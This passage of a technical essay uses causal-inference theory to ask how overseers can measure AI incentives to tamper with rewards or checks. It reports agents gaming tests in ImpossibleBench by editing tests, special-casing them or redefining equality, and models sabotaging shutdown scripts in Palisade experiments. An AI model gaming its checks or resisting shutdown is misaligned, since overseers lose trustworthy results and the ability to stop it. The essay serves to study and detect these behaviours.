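The experiment would reveal the training process's goal, though, which may not be the finished model's goal. Kenton and colleagues compare the case to a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent by this definition. The thermostat and its designers together do count as one, because the designers would have built it differently. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning are also frozen after training, and would adapt only if someone retrained them. Ward and colleagues apply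 the same test to a neural network's internals. If the people giving feedback had rewarded other behaviour, training would have produced different weights, so the internals count as the decision. The way those internals produce behaviour would have stayed the same.

A language model can adapt within a run to what it reads, so overseers might just tell it that edits no longer benefit it. This may not be equivalent to actually removing the benefit. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* reports an experiment with two models in which describing an incentive in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, while changing the resources the models worked with raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%.

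Thinking through such experiments has already exposed mistakes in diagrams. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues analysed a recommender system that uses a model of the user's original opinions to maximise predicted clicks. Their diagram has no path from the recommendations through the user's later opinions to the predicted clicks, so it rules out an incentive to change those opinions. But developers commonly build the click predictor from past user data. If users reacted differently to what they saw, the predictor would be different, and so would the policy trained on it. The system would then be adapting to how its recommendations change people, which the original diagram does not show. Everitt and colleagues probably had another kind of predictor in mind, but Kenton and colleagues point out that the diagram is the same for both. They conclude that designers can trust this kind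 of analysis only when no mechanism, except those of the decisions, responds to another mechanism.

### Early tests for hidden incentives

Two years before that definition, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already closed off a channel and retrained to see the effect, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

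Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick it up more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. A learner that is too weak or unlucky may not pursue a revealed incentive, so the researchers built environments simple enough that they could expect any revealed incentive to show up in behaviour.

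One environment asks the learner to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them fixes the other at zero on the next step, which makes it easy to predict. The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
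|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point of reward now and costs it a full point on the next step. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to care only about the current reward, so an agent that behaves as intended should always defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it gives up reward now to improve its future situation.

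Simple learners passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed. To prevent this, they rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifice benefited whichever learner came next. This reduced the unwanted cooperation to nearly its original level, although learners in populations of ten with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

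Q-learning failed the second test even without a population. In 10 of 30 runs the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, but with rotation it never did. The agent usually repeated its last move, which made the average reward for cooperating look about as high as the average for defecting. It failed only from a contrived starting point and otherwise always learned to defect.

These results complicate the argument from missing paths. An agent that maximises only its current reward has no incentive to invest in later steps, yet some of these agents learned to do so. With population-based training, the selection process rewarded the investment, and a diagram of one learner would omit that process. With Q-learning, the agent learned a policy that was not optimal for its stated objective, while the formal definition of an incentive covers only optimal policies.

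Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, in which population-based training raised accuracy but made users' interests drift faster and further. Rotating the learners made no significant difference to this drift, perhaps because the user populations in the different copies grew apart. Unchanged behaviour after such an intervention may mean only that the intervention failed to close the channel.

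### Tasks that can be passed only by cheating

Retraining a large model many times is expensive, but overseers can also choose tasks for which a simple pass rate answers the question. On an ordinary coding task, someone has to examine each pass to see whether the agent earned it. If no honest solution can pass, the first term below is zero:

P(pass) = P(honest pass) + P(pass by cheating)

The pass rate is then the rate of successful cheating.

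Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created such tasks by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. In one version they changed a single expected answer, so that, for example, a function that should return 4 had to return 5 to pass. In the other they kept the right answer and added a test that required a wrong one, so that the tests contradicted each other. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flaw. The benchmark has 349 tasks that involve fixing bugs in large programs and 103 that involve writing a single function, each in both versions. For the bug-fixing tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that the reference solution could pass, or that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

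GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On single-function tasks with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. On average across all the models, they cheated more often on bug-fixing tasks whose original versions were easier, possibly because cheating in a large program also requires understanding it.

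The agents cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted how often a function had run so they could return a different answer each time, or redefined equality so that a comparison always succeeded. Editing tests made up at least 79% of the successful cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder in the contradictory bug-fixing tasks, whereas GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

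Zhong and colleagues also made the tests read-only and reverted any changes before scoring, which in practice implements do(*F* = *f*₀). Cheating fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that relied on editing the tests. The remaining cheating left the test file untouched, so it was gaming rather than tampering. Hiding the tests altogether brought the cheating rate close to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

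The pass rate misses cheating attempts that fail, and it can also count agents that did not know they were cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs written to cope with unexpected tests. In another run, Claude Opus 4.1 passed an incorrect test and justified this as backward compatibility. The researchers could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

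### Current cheating rates and what they leave open

More recent models vary widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

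These figures are not comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*. Gray Swan has to decide which actions count as cheating, because agents can complete its tasks honestly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the category includes tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The failure was serious, but the agent did not influence the process that scored it.

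Rates also depend heavily on instructions. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5's rate on single-function tasks with contradictory tests fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one, which told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Obedience to an order to pass the tests does not seem to fully explain the high rate. When Zhong and colleagues dropped that order and asked only for a function that met the specification, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. On the bug-fixing tasks, letting agents flag a broken task and leave lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

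The same prompt can reduce cheating in some models and increase it in others. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure, but the warnings increased cheating in four models.

A high rate is compatible with an agent that cares only about passing, one that takes the tests to be part of what the user wants, and one that has not noticed the conflict. Asking the agent afterwards does not settle which it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*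 gives cheating rates in these tests of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each.

To separate such explanations, experimenters need a condition in which the explanations predict different behaviour. A 2025 dispute about AI systems that resisted shutdown depended on which condition experimenters chose for this purpose.

### The shutdown-resistance dispute

In July 2025, Palisade Research's *shutdown resistance* described experiments in which language models worked through simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run.

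The problem of diagnosis is the same for a shutdown script, even though the script is not part of the reward process. The sabotage could have come from a drive to survive or from an attempt to finish the maths problems. Palisade asked the models for both the answers and the shutdown, and they could not deliver both.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the second explanation by removing the ambiguity from the instructions. In its version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84% of runs when the instructions only told it to allow the shutdown. When they also said that this took precedence over all other instructions, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied when told that it would be deleted and replaced after the shutdown. With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The team also removed the conflict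 by asking for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. The team concluded that the original environment provided little evidence of a survival drive.

Palisade Research had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, with less success. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs after being told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". The exact wording mattered, since Google DeepMind found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than DeepMind's even in DeepMind's environment. Palisade also found that every model it tested resisted shutdown substantially more when the prompt warned that the model would never run again, although Palisade thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional.

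Palisade replied to Google DeepMind that it had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival drive, and it agreed that much of the behaviour came from a push to complete the task. But it disagreed about how much the successful prompt showed. It said that the instruction to give shutdown precedence had not eliminated resistance in every model it tested, and that there are so many possible prompts that experimenters can always find one that removes a particular behaviour, without learning when the behaviour will return.

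Google DeepMind's extra conditions weaken the survival explanation, at least for this environment, but they do not show that the original behaviour was harmless. An agent that needs a running computer to finish its task can gain by disabling the shutdown script, whether or not it values survival. In a causal influence diagram, that incentive would appear as a path from disabling the script, through the running computer, to the completed task. Clear instructions gave the models a reason not to disable the script, but only in the situations the instructions covered.

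*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist in ways that lead to catastrophe. It also notes that, for twelve of the models Palisade tested, most of the results could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

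## The view that no experiment can measure the defined quantity

Every experiment described so far compares different groups of runs, but the definition of an instrumental control incentive compares two versions of the same run. For the coding agent, the definition requires the reward that would follow if the agent took one action while the test file had the value it would have had under a different action. On this view, no experiment can measure that reward in general, and overseers who report a value for it have either measured something else or relied on an assumption they cannot check.

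### Two models with the same experimental results

An agent presses one of two buttons, *D* = 0 or *D* = 1. A lamp *W* is then off (0) or on (1). A sensor copies the state of the lamp, so its reading *X* equals *W*. The reward *U* is 1 if the reading and the lamp differ, and 0 if they match.

In models A and B, a fair coin sets the lamp. The buttons do nothing in model A, but in model B pressing button 1 then switches the lamp to the opposite state.

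| Coin | Model A, button 0 | Model A, button 1 | Model B, button 0 | Model B, button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Off | Off | Off | On |
| Heads | On | On | On | Off |

Overseers who only watch will see the same things in both models. The lamp is on half the time whichever button the agent presses, the sensor is always right, and the reward is always 0. Interventions don't distinguish the models either. If the overseers choose the button, the lamp is still on half the time. If they set the lamp, the sensor follows it and the reward stays at 0. If they fix the reading at "on", it is wrong half the time, so the reward averages ½ under either button. If they set both the lamp and the reading, the reward depends only on whether the two values match.

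Now suppose the agent presses button 0, but the sensor gives the reading it would have given under button 1. In model A the lamp would have been in the same state under either button, so the reading is still correct and the reward is 0. In model B the lamp would have been in the opposite state, so the reading is wrong and the reward is 1. The rewards are the same if the agent presses button 1 and the sensor gives its reading for button 0. The indirect effect through the sensor is therefore 0 in model A and 1 in model B. Every policy is optimal because every policy earns 0, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the sensor in model B but not in model A.

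The causal diagram cannot distinguish the models, because an arrow from the button to the lamp allows the button to affect the reward but does not guarantee that it does. In model B, the button changes both the lamp and the reading, and the two changes cancel out in the reward.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim et al., 2022) gives a medical example with the same structure. A coin flip determines who receives a treatment, and half the patients in each group recover. One patient took the treatment and died. This patient would have died anyway if the treatment affects nobody, but would certainly have survived without it if the treatment reverses every patient's outcome. A randomised trial would produce the same results in both cases.

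The paper proves that such examples are typical. Observational, interventional and counterfactual quantities form three layers, from lowest to highest. A layer *collapses* into a lower one for a given model if every other model that matches the given model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that this almost never happens, in the sense that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse. The theorem covers models whose arrows form no loops and whose observed variables take finitely many values.

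To show that experimental results do not determine counterfactuals, the proof alters a model slightly. It takes two settings of the noise under which some variable would respond differently to an intervention, and swaps those responses with a small probability. This leaves the results of every experiment the same but changes the probability that particular responses to different interventions occur together in one case.

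The theorem implies that there will usually be some counterfactual question that experiments cannot answer, but it does not establish which. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* warns against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result, since researchers can often answer such questions by adding assumptions.

Engineers also don't choose their systems at random. The paper describes an exception in which one variable copies another, so any model that matches the experiments must also match the counterfactuals. Much software works like this. If the lamp had no coin and each button always produced the same state, overseers could press each button once and know what the other button would have done.

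### Counterfactuals that experiments can and cannot settle

The theorem does not tell overseers which individual counterfactual questions experiments can answer, so they need another method for that. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) provides an algorithm that takes a causal diagram and a counterfactual question, and either returns a formula for the answer in terms of experimental results or reports failure. Shpitser and Pearl prove that when the algorithm fails, no such formula exists.

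Some questions about individual cases can be answered. Suppose that in 100 logged runs the coding agent edits the test file in 60 and leaves it alone in 40, and that 30 of those 40 pass. In a second random group of 100 runs, the overseers block all edits, and 50 runs pass. Blocking edits should make no difference to runs in which the agent would not have edited, so those runs account for about 30 of the 50 passes. The remaining 20 must come from the 60 or so runs in which the agent would have edited. So about a third of the runs with an edit would have passed without it, although nobody ran any of them both ways. Shpitser and Pearl note that this calculation works for any diagram, provided there are only two possible actions.

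Questions about how the same case would turn out under two different actions are harder, because experiments alone do not answer them. In the earlier example, the share of tasks that the agent passes with an open test file but would fail with a locked one could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Determining that share takes a further assumption, such as *monotonicity*, which here means that locking the file never turns a failure into a pass.

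The statistician Philip Dawid objects to relying on such assumptions. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he points out that nobody can observe what would have happened under the action not taken, or check a model of it against data, even though the conclusions may depend on that model. He argues that people choosing an action don't need counterfactuals, because they can compare the range of outcomes each action leads to. For example, an overseer deciding whether to lock the test file can compare the pass rates with the file locked and unlocked. Counterfactuals matter when someone asks what caused a past outcome, and Dawid accepts that the answer may then stay ambiguous however much data there is.

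Dawid returned to the dispute in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), where he called a proposal by Pearl and others "dangerously misguided". The proposal would have doctors consider how many patients a treatment saves and how many it kills, even where trials reveal only the difference between the two numbers. Höltgen and Williamson offer an alternative in *Causal modelling without counterfactuals and individualised effects* (2024). They treat causal inference as predicting outcomes under each treatment for a finite population, so that people can test all of the assumptions as well as the predictions.

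Dawid's objection is too broad if it covers every counterfactual, because overseers could calculate the one about the 60 edited runs from ordinary data. It does apply to the indirect effect in the lamp example, which depends on the state of one lamp under two buttons.

### The experimenters' reply

People who favour experiments can answer that the lamp example is harmless. Neither button earns any reward in either model, so training on reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one over the other. If model B still has an incentive under the formal definition, that definition may cover more than overseers need.

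But the same problem can arise when the agent's choice does affect its reward. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, construct a pair of models, here M and N, in which an action influences a state that is either 0 or 1. A noise term with three equally likely values also influences the state:

| Noise | Model M, action 0 | Model M, action 1 | Model N, action 0 | Model N, action 1 |
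|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A checker copies the state. The reward is 1 if the state is 1, if the checker reads 1, or if a separate fair coin lands heads. In both models, action 0 gives an average reward of 5/6 and action 1 gives 2/3, so an optimal agent always chooses action 0.

To apply the definition of an instrumental control incentive, we suppose that the agent takes action 0 while the checker gives the reading it would have given under action 1. In model M, either the state or the reading is then 1 for every value of the noise, so the average reward rises to 1. In model N, both are 0 in the third row, where only the coin can produce a reward, so the average stays at 5/6. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the checker in M but not in N, even though every ordinary experiment gives the same results in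 both models.

The experimenters answer more generally that overseers protect a system by changing something, such as restoring a file, fixing a reading or blocking an action. The result of each change is an interventional quantity, and all interventional quantities are the same in the two models. In both M and N, fixing the checker's reading at 0 leaves the average reward at 5/6, and fixing it at 1 raises the average to 1. An overseer deciding whether to protect the checker would therefore have the same reasons in either model.

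This is a good answer for overseers choosing between such safeguards. It works less well for designers who build the counterfactual quantity into training, for example by using path-specific objectives. Suppose designers score the agent with the lamp's sensor held at the reading it would have given under button 0. In model B, pressing button 1 earns a reward of 1, so the agent will learn to press it. In model A, neither button earns anything. Designers who could not tell the models apart would not know what behaviour they were training.

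### Recanting witnesses

The lamp and the state in models M and N cause trouble for the same reason. The action influences each variable, which then affects the reward both through the checker and along a path that bypasses it. To measure the effect through the checker alone, the checker must receive the variable's value under one action while the rest of the system receives its value under the other.

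Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story, because the variable can take a different value along each path. They prove that experiments cannot identify the effect along the chosen paths when there is a recanting witness. When there is none, experiments can identify the effect if the noise terms of different variables are independent.

Their illustration concerns AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. Researchers would therefore need to know whether each patient would get pneumonia with AZT and whether the same patient would get it without AZT, and no trial can reveal both.

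The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered because, in this diagram, headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. Researchers therefore never need to combine the headaches a patient would have on AZT with the headaches the same patient would have without it.

The theorem rules out a formula that works for every system with a given diagram, but a particular system may be simpler than its diagram allows. Avin and colleagues mention, for example, that the effect can be identifiable despite a recanting witness if all the relationships are linear.

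### One and two steps of reward tampering

The criterion also applies to Everitt and colleagues' diagram of reward tampering, in which an agent's actions can change the settings of its reward function. Combining the two papers shows where experiments are no longer enough.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the next state *S*₂ depends on the current state and the action. The next settings *θ*₂ depend on both of these, as well as on the current settings and the intended reward function. The reward at the next step is *R*(*S*₂; *θ*₂), so the first action affects it along two paths, one through the state and one through the settings.

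At this first step, no variable that the action influences feeds both paths. If the noise terms are independent, overseers can start from the same state and settings each time, randomise the first action, and record the state and settings that follow. The expected reward when the state follows action *a* but the settings follow action *d* is then

Σ P(*S*₂ = *s* under do(*a*)) × P(*θ*₂ = *t* under do(*d*)) × *R*(*s*; *t*)

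where the sum runs over all states *s* and settings *t*.

In a noisy version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, rocks are correctly set to −1. Pushing a rock gets it into the goal area 80% of the time, and stepping on the rock tile changes the setting to +1 in 90% of attempts. An agent that pushes the rock receives −0.8 on average. If the setting instead took the value it would have had after the agent stepped on the tile, it would average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the expected reward would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Overseers can estimate every number in this calculation from ordinary experiments.

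The settings two steps ahead are different. The intermediate state *S*₂ influences both the later settings *θ*₃ and the later state *S*₃, and each of those influences the reward at step 3. This makes *S*₂ a recanting witness. Even if overseers fix the agent's second action, the expected reward becomes

Σ P(*S*₂ = *s* under *a*, and *S*₂ = *s*′ under *d*) × *Q*(*s*, *s*′)

where *Q*(*s*, *s*′) is the average reward if the state develops from *s* and the settings develop from *s*′ after action *d*. With independent noise, experiments can supply *Q*. They can also show how often *s* follows action *a* and how often *s*′ follows action *d*. They do not show how often the two would occur in the same case, which is exactly what separates model A from model B.

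If the agent chooses its second action after seeing *S*₂, that action is another recanting witness, because it also affects both the later state and the later settings. This is why Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed path-specific objectives, need a simulation when an effect extends beyond one time step.

For the coding agent, the intermediate state might be whether its first command installed a software package. The package could help it write a correct program, but it could also let a script overwrite the tests. Overseers interested only in the second route would have to combine the program that results from one installation outcome with the test file that results from the other.

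The problem may not arise in a real system. If every move in the gridworld is deterministic, overseers can try both first actions and learn *S*₂ under each. Designers who know all the equations can calculate the quantity without experiments.

### The assumption of independent noise

The one-step result assumes that the noise terms of different variables are independent of each other, which experiments can only partly check. Everitt and colleagues build this assumption into the model they use to define incentives.

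To see what this excludes, consider a checker that reads 0 or 1. The reward is always 0 under action 0, and under action 1 it is 1 if the reading matches a hidden key. A separate fair coin sets the reading under each action. The key may come from a third coin or from the coin that sets the reading under action 0.

Ordinary experiments give the same results with a third coin as with a shared coin. Under action 1, the reading matches the key half the time, whether the checker runs normally or the overseers fix the reading. Under action 0, the key makes no difference. But if the agent takes action 1 while the checker gives its reading for action 0, that reading matches the key half the time with a third coin and always with a shared coin. The formula for one step would give ½ in both cases, which is wrong for the shared coin.

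This diagram has no recanting witness, because the action affects the checker and the reward separately. The formula is wrong because it relies on a *cross-world assumption*, a claim about how the same case would behave under two actions that cannot both be taken. The assumption here is that the reading under action 0 is unrelated to the reward under action 1.

Some violations would show up in experiments. For example, if a slow server both corrupted readings and delayed programs, overseers might see the relationship between reading and reward change when they set the reading themselves. The hidden key produces no such change. Designers may still have good reasons to rule out a shared coin, such as knowing that two parts of the code draw separate random numbers, but those reasons come from the code, not from experiments.

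### Showing the reward process a different action

Sometimes overseers can sample the combination directly instead of calculating it, using a technique that Raghavan and Bareinboim call *counterfactual randomisation*. It changes the value that one downstream mechanism receives without changing what the others receive, whereas an ordinary intervention on a variable changes it for everything downstream.

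Their example is a camera system that issues speeding tickets. Auditors suspect that it penalises cars of certain colours. A car's colour could affect the decision directly, and it could also affect how fast the car goes, for instance if other drivers react to a red car. The auditors want to know how the system would treat a red car that had been driven as a blue car would be. They can film a blue car and change its colour in the footage, so that the car's speed stays the same and only the ticketing system receives the new colour.

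This works even if something unobserved affects both the speed and the decision, such as an obstacle in the road that also distorts the video. The obstacle is part of the same footage, so the auditors need not assume that the noise terms are independent.

Overseers could do the same with a coding agent by giving one action to the task and another to the reward process. They would let the agent write its program as usual, then give the scoring script the test file that a different action would have left. They can produce that file themselves if it depends only on the task and the action. The technique also solves the hidden-key problem. If the checker receives action 0 and the rest of the reward process receives action 1, the reading matches the key half the time with separate coins and every time with a shared coin.

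A related procedure records the action an agent was about to take and then randomises what happens. For example, the program that carries out the agent's commands could intercept each attempt to edit the tests and decide at random whether to let it through. This measures the effect of blocking in just the runs where the agent chose to edit, and it works however many other actions the agent had available.

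Neither procedure solves the lamp problem. Overseers can change a mechanism's input only from a variable that feeds it directly, and both the sensor and the reward depend on the button only through the lamp. Overseers could feed the sensor a lamp state they choose, but they would then be measuring a controlled effect, and would not learn what state this particular lamp would have been in under the other button.

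*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) changes the question by restating indirect effects as predictions about future trials in which researchers can manipulate separate parts of a treatment. With smoking, for example, they might give people nicotine without the other contents of a cigarette, or the reverse. The paper proves that this approach and the counterfactual one stay closely linked in a structural causal model with independent noise, except when there is a recanting witness. In the lamp example, designers would need to install a second lamp for the sensor, and an experiment on that system would not settle how the original one works.

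Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove a limit on all such methods. They consider the set of all distributions that experimenters could sample if they could apply counterfactual randomisation to every variable. Whatever the causal diagram, a counterfactual quantity outside that set cannot be computed from the distributions in it without further assumptions about the form of the equations.

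At the lower layers, a suitable diagram sometimes lets researchers work out the effect of an intervention from logs alone, or use ordinary experiments to work out a counterfactual that they could have sampled directly. But Raghavan and Bareinboim show that no diagram lets researchers work out the exact value of a counterfactual that they can't sample even in principle. Data from counterfactual randomisation can still narrow the range of values it could take.

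The theorem assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, so it does not cover software that designers know to be deterministic. The techniques also have to be available in practice. Park and Lee (2026) make a similar point in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* about agents that choose among counterfactual actions, and require the modeller to list which of those actions the environment supports.

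### Replaying software

All these limits depend on the premise that a case can go through a given mechanism only once. This is reasonable for a patient. Raghavan and Bareinboim note that even if an antidote reversed a drug's effects, the patient might have developed a tolerance, so a second trial would in effect test a different patient.

Software may be an exception. If the lamp is a program, overseers can replay it from the same saved state and random seed, once with each button. The lamp comes out the same both times in model A but changes in model B. Overseers can then give the reward function the lamp from one run and the sensor reading from the other, which yields the indirect effect. The 2026 limit does not apply, because its premise rules out the data that a replay provides. The same method could determine the effect of an agent's first action on its reward settings two steps later,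 if the whole environment can be restored.

So an experiment can measure the defined quantity if the system is fully replayable. The remaining question is exactly what a seed holds fixed.

Language models turn a prompt into probabilities for the next token, and a sampler uses random numbers to pick one. Samplers that follow the same probabilities can still differ in what they would have picked if the prompt had been different. Suppose the coding agent edits the tests 40% of the time, repairs the program 40% of the time and stops 20% of the time. Adding a warning to the prompt changes these to 20%, 40% and 40%. Overseers replay the runs in which the agent edited the tests, this time with the warning but with the same random numbers.

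A simple sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the options in a fixed order and checks where a random number falls. Another common method, the *Gumbel-max* sampler, adds separate random noise to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the highest total. All the samplers below produce the right percentages with and without the warning:

| Sampler | Still edits | Repairs instead | Stops instead |
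|---|---|---|---|
| Interval, in the order edit, repair, stop | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Interval, in the order repair, edit, stop | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gumbel-max | 50% | 17% | 33% |

The warning would have turned half of the edits into repairs under one interval order and none under the other. Reordering the options changes this fraction without changing how often the agent chooses each option.

In 2019 Michael Oberst and David Sontag showed that experimental data cannot resolve this kind of ambiguity. To narrow it, they proposed a condition that a case may switch to a new option only if the change makes that option more likely relative to the old one. The Gumbel-max sampler always satisfies this condition, but both interval samplers also satisfy it in this example, so overseers cannot use it to decide which row to believe. In 2024 Ivi Chatzi and colleagues used the Gumbel-max approach to generate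 the text a language model would have written if an earlier part had been different. Their method gives a definite answer because it specifies the sampler.

Overseers who know which sampler their system uses can replay it and get a definite answer too, but it is hard to call that answer a fact about the agent's incentives. A programmer could write the lamp's rule as "use the coin" or as "use the coin, and reverse it for button 1". The lamp would be on half the time under each button in both versions, but only the second would give the agent an instrumental control incentive on the sensor. Overseers can check whether the diagnosis depends on the sampler by repeating the analysis with several samplers. If the diagnosis changes, they have learned mostly about the random-number code and little about what the agent would do.

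Even with a shared seed, the original run and the replay can also stop using the same random numbers for the same choices. If the changed prompt makes the agent write one extra token, every later random number may be used for a different choice. The fifth number, for example, might be used to pick a file name in the original run and a command in the replay. Engineers can reserve separate random numbers for each purpose, but they have to decide which events in the two runs count as the same.

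People and live services pose a more basic problem, because overseers cannot restore them to an earlier state. A rater who has judged one version of a program may remember it when judging another. A website may have new content, or may already have processed the agent's first request. Overseers can make the system replayable by replacing the rater with a model trained on past ratings, but they then learn how the model would have responded rather than how the rater would have.

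How a person's involvement affects the experiment depends on where in the process the person acts. Suppose a human rater gives the final score after reading a program and a test report. Overseers can replay the agent to obtain a program from one action and a report from another, then show the combination to a rater who has seen neither. That rater needs to judge only once, because the definition of an incentive compares averages and other randomly chosen raters can score the unmodified runs.

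No such arrangement works when the person comes earlier and influences both the task and the reward. In a recommendation system, what a user sees today may change both what they look for tomorrow and how they rate it. Overseers would need to know how the same user would have changed after seeing something else, but they can show each user only one history.

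## The view that bounds and rankings are enough

Overseers who cannot replay a system may still be able to narrow an incentive's strength to a range, and a range is often enough for the decision they face. If an incentive has a strength of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, designers have reason to change the setup whether the true figure is 0.8 or 0.95. If they have time to fix only one of two setups, they only need to know which has the stronger incentive.

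The lamp example shows how this can work. The reward there is 1 only if the sensor's reading and the lamp differ. When the lamp was on half the time under either button, experiments showed only that the indirect effect through the sensor was between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that the lamp is on in 10% of runs under button 0 and in 90% under button 1.

The indirect effect is the share of cases in which the two buttons would leave the lamp in different states. Out of 100 cases, 10 lamps are on under button 0 and 90 under button 1, so button 1 must light at least 80 lamps that button 0 would leave off. The buttons could also make a difference in all 100 cases, if the ten lamps that are on under button 0 are the same ten that are off under button 1. The effect therefore lies between 0.8 and 1, and the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the sensor in every model that fits the data.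 In general, if the lamp is on with probability *p*₀ under button 0 and *p*₁ under button 1,

|*p*₁ − *p*₀| ≤ effect ≤ the smaller of *p*₀ + *p*₁ and 2 − *p*₀ − *p*₁

Overseers could get an exact answer of 0.8 for the effect by assuming monotonicity, which here means that button 1 never turns off a lamp that button 0 would have left on. Experiments could have refuted this assumption by showing that the lamp was on less often under button 1, but they cannot confirm it. The figures of 10% and 90% are possible whether button 1 turns off ten lamps or none. Someone who knows the wiring may have good grounds for the assumption, but overseers who only want to know whether the incentive exists don't need it.

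### Ranges from logs and trials

Even ordinary logs narrow the range of possible answers to a causal question, whatever hidden factors are at work. Charles Manski and James Robins showed this around 1990, according to Bellot and Chiappa (2024) in *Towards Estimating Bounds on the Effect of Policies under Unobserved Confounding*.

Suppose engineers leave the coding agent's test file open on half of its tasks and lock it on the other half, deciding case by case. The logs show:

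| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| File open | 20% | 30% |
| File locked | 40% | 10% |

If the file were open on every task, the pass rate would be between 20% and 70%. The half of the tasks where it was already open contribute 20 percentage points. The logs contain no open-file results for the other half, so those tasks could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points. By the same reasoning, the pass rate would be between 40% and 90% if the file were locked on every task. The width of each range is the share of tasks on which the engineers did the opposite.

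In the 1990s Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl turned finding such ranges into an optimisation problem. Every task here belongs to one of four types: it passes only with the file open, only with it locked, in both cases, or in neither. A computer can find the smallest and largest values of the quantity being bounded across all mixtures of these types that fit the data.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) uses this approach for questions about individual cases and gives formulas that combine logs with trials. In the earlier example, the pass rate in the trial was 60% with the file open and 50% with it locked, so the share of tasks that pass only with the file open was between 10% and 50%. In the logs above, any such task must appear either as a pass with the file open or as a failure with it locked. Those two groups make up only 30% of tasks, so the range narrows to between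 10% and 30%.

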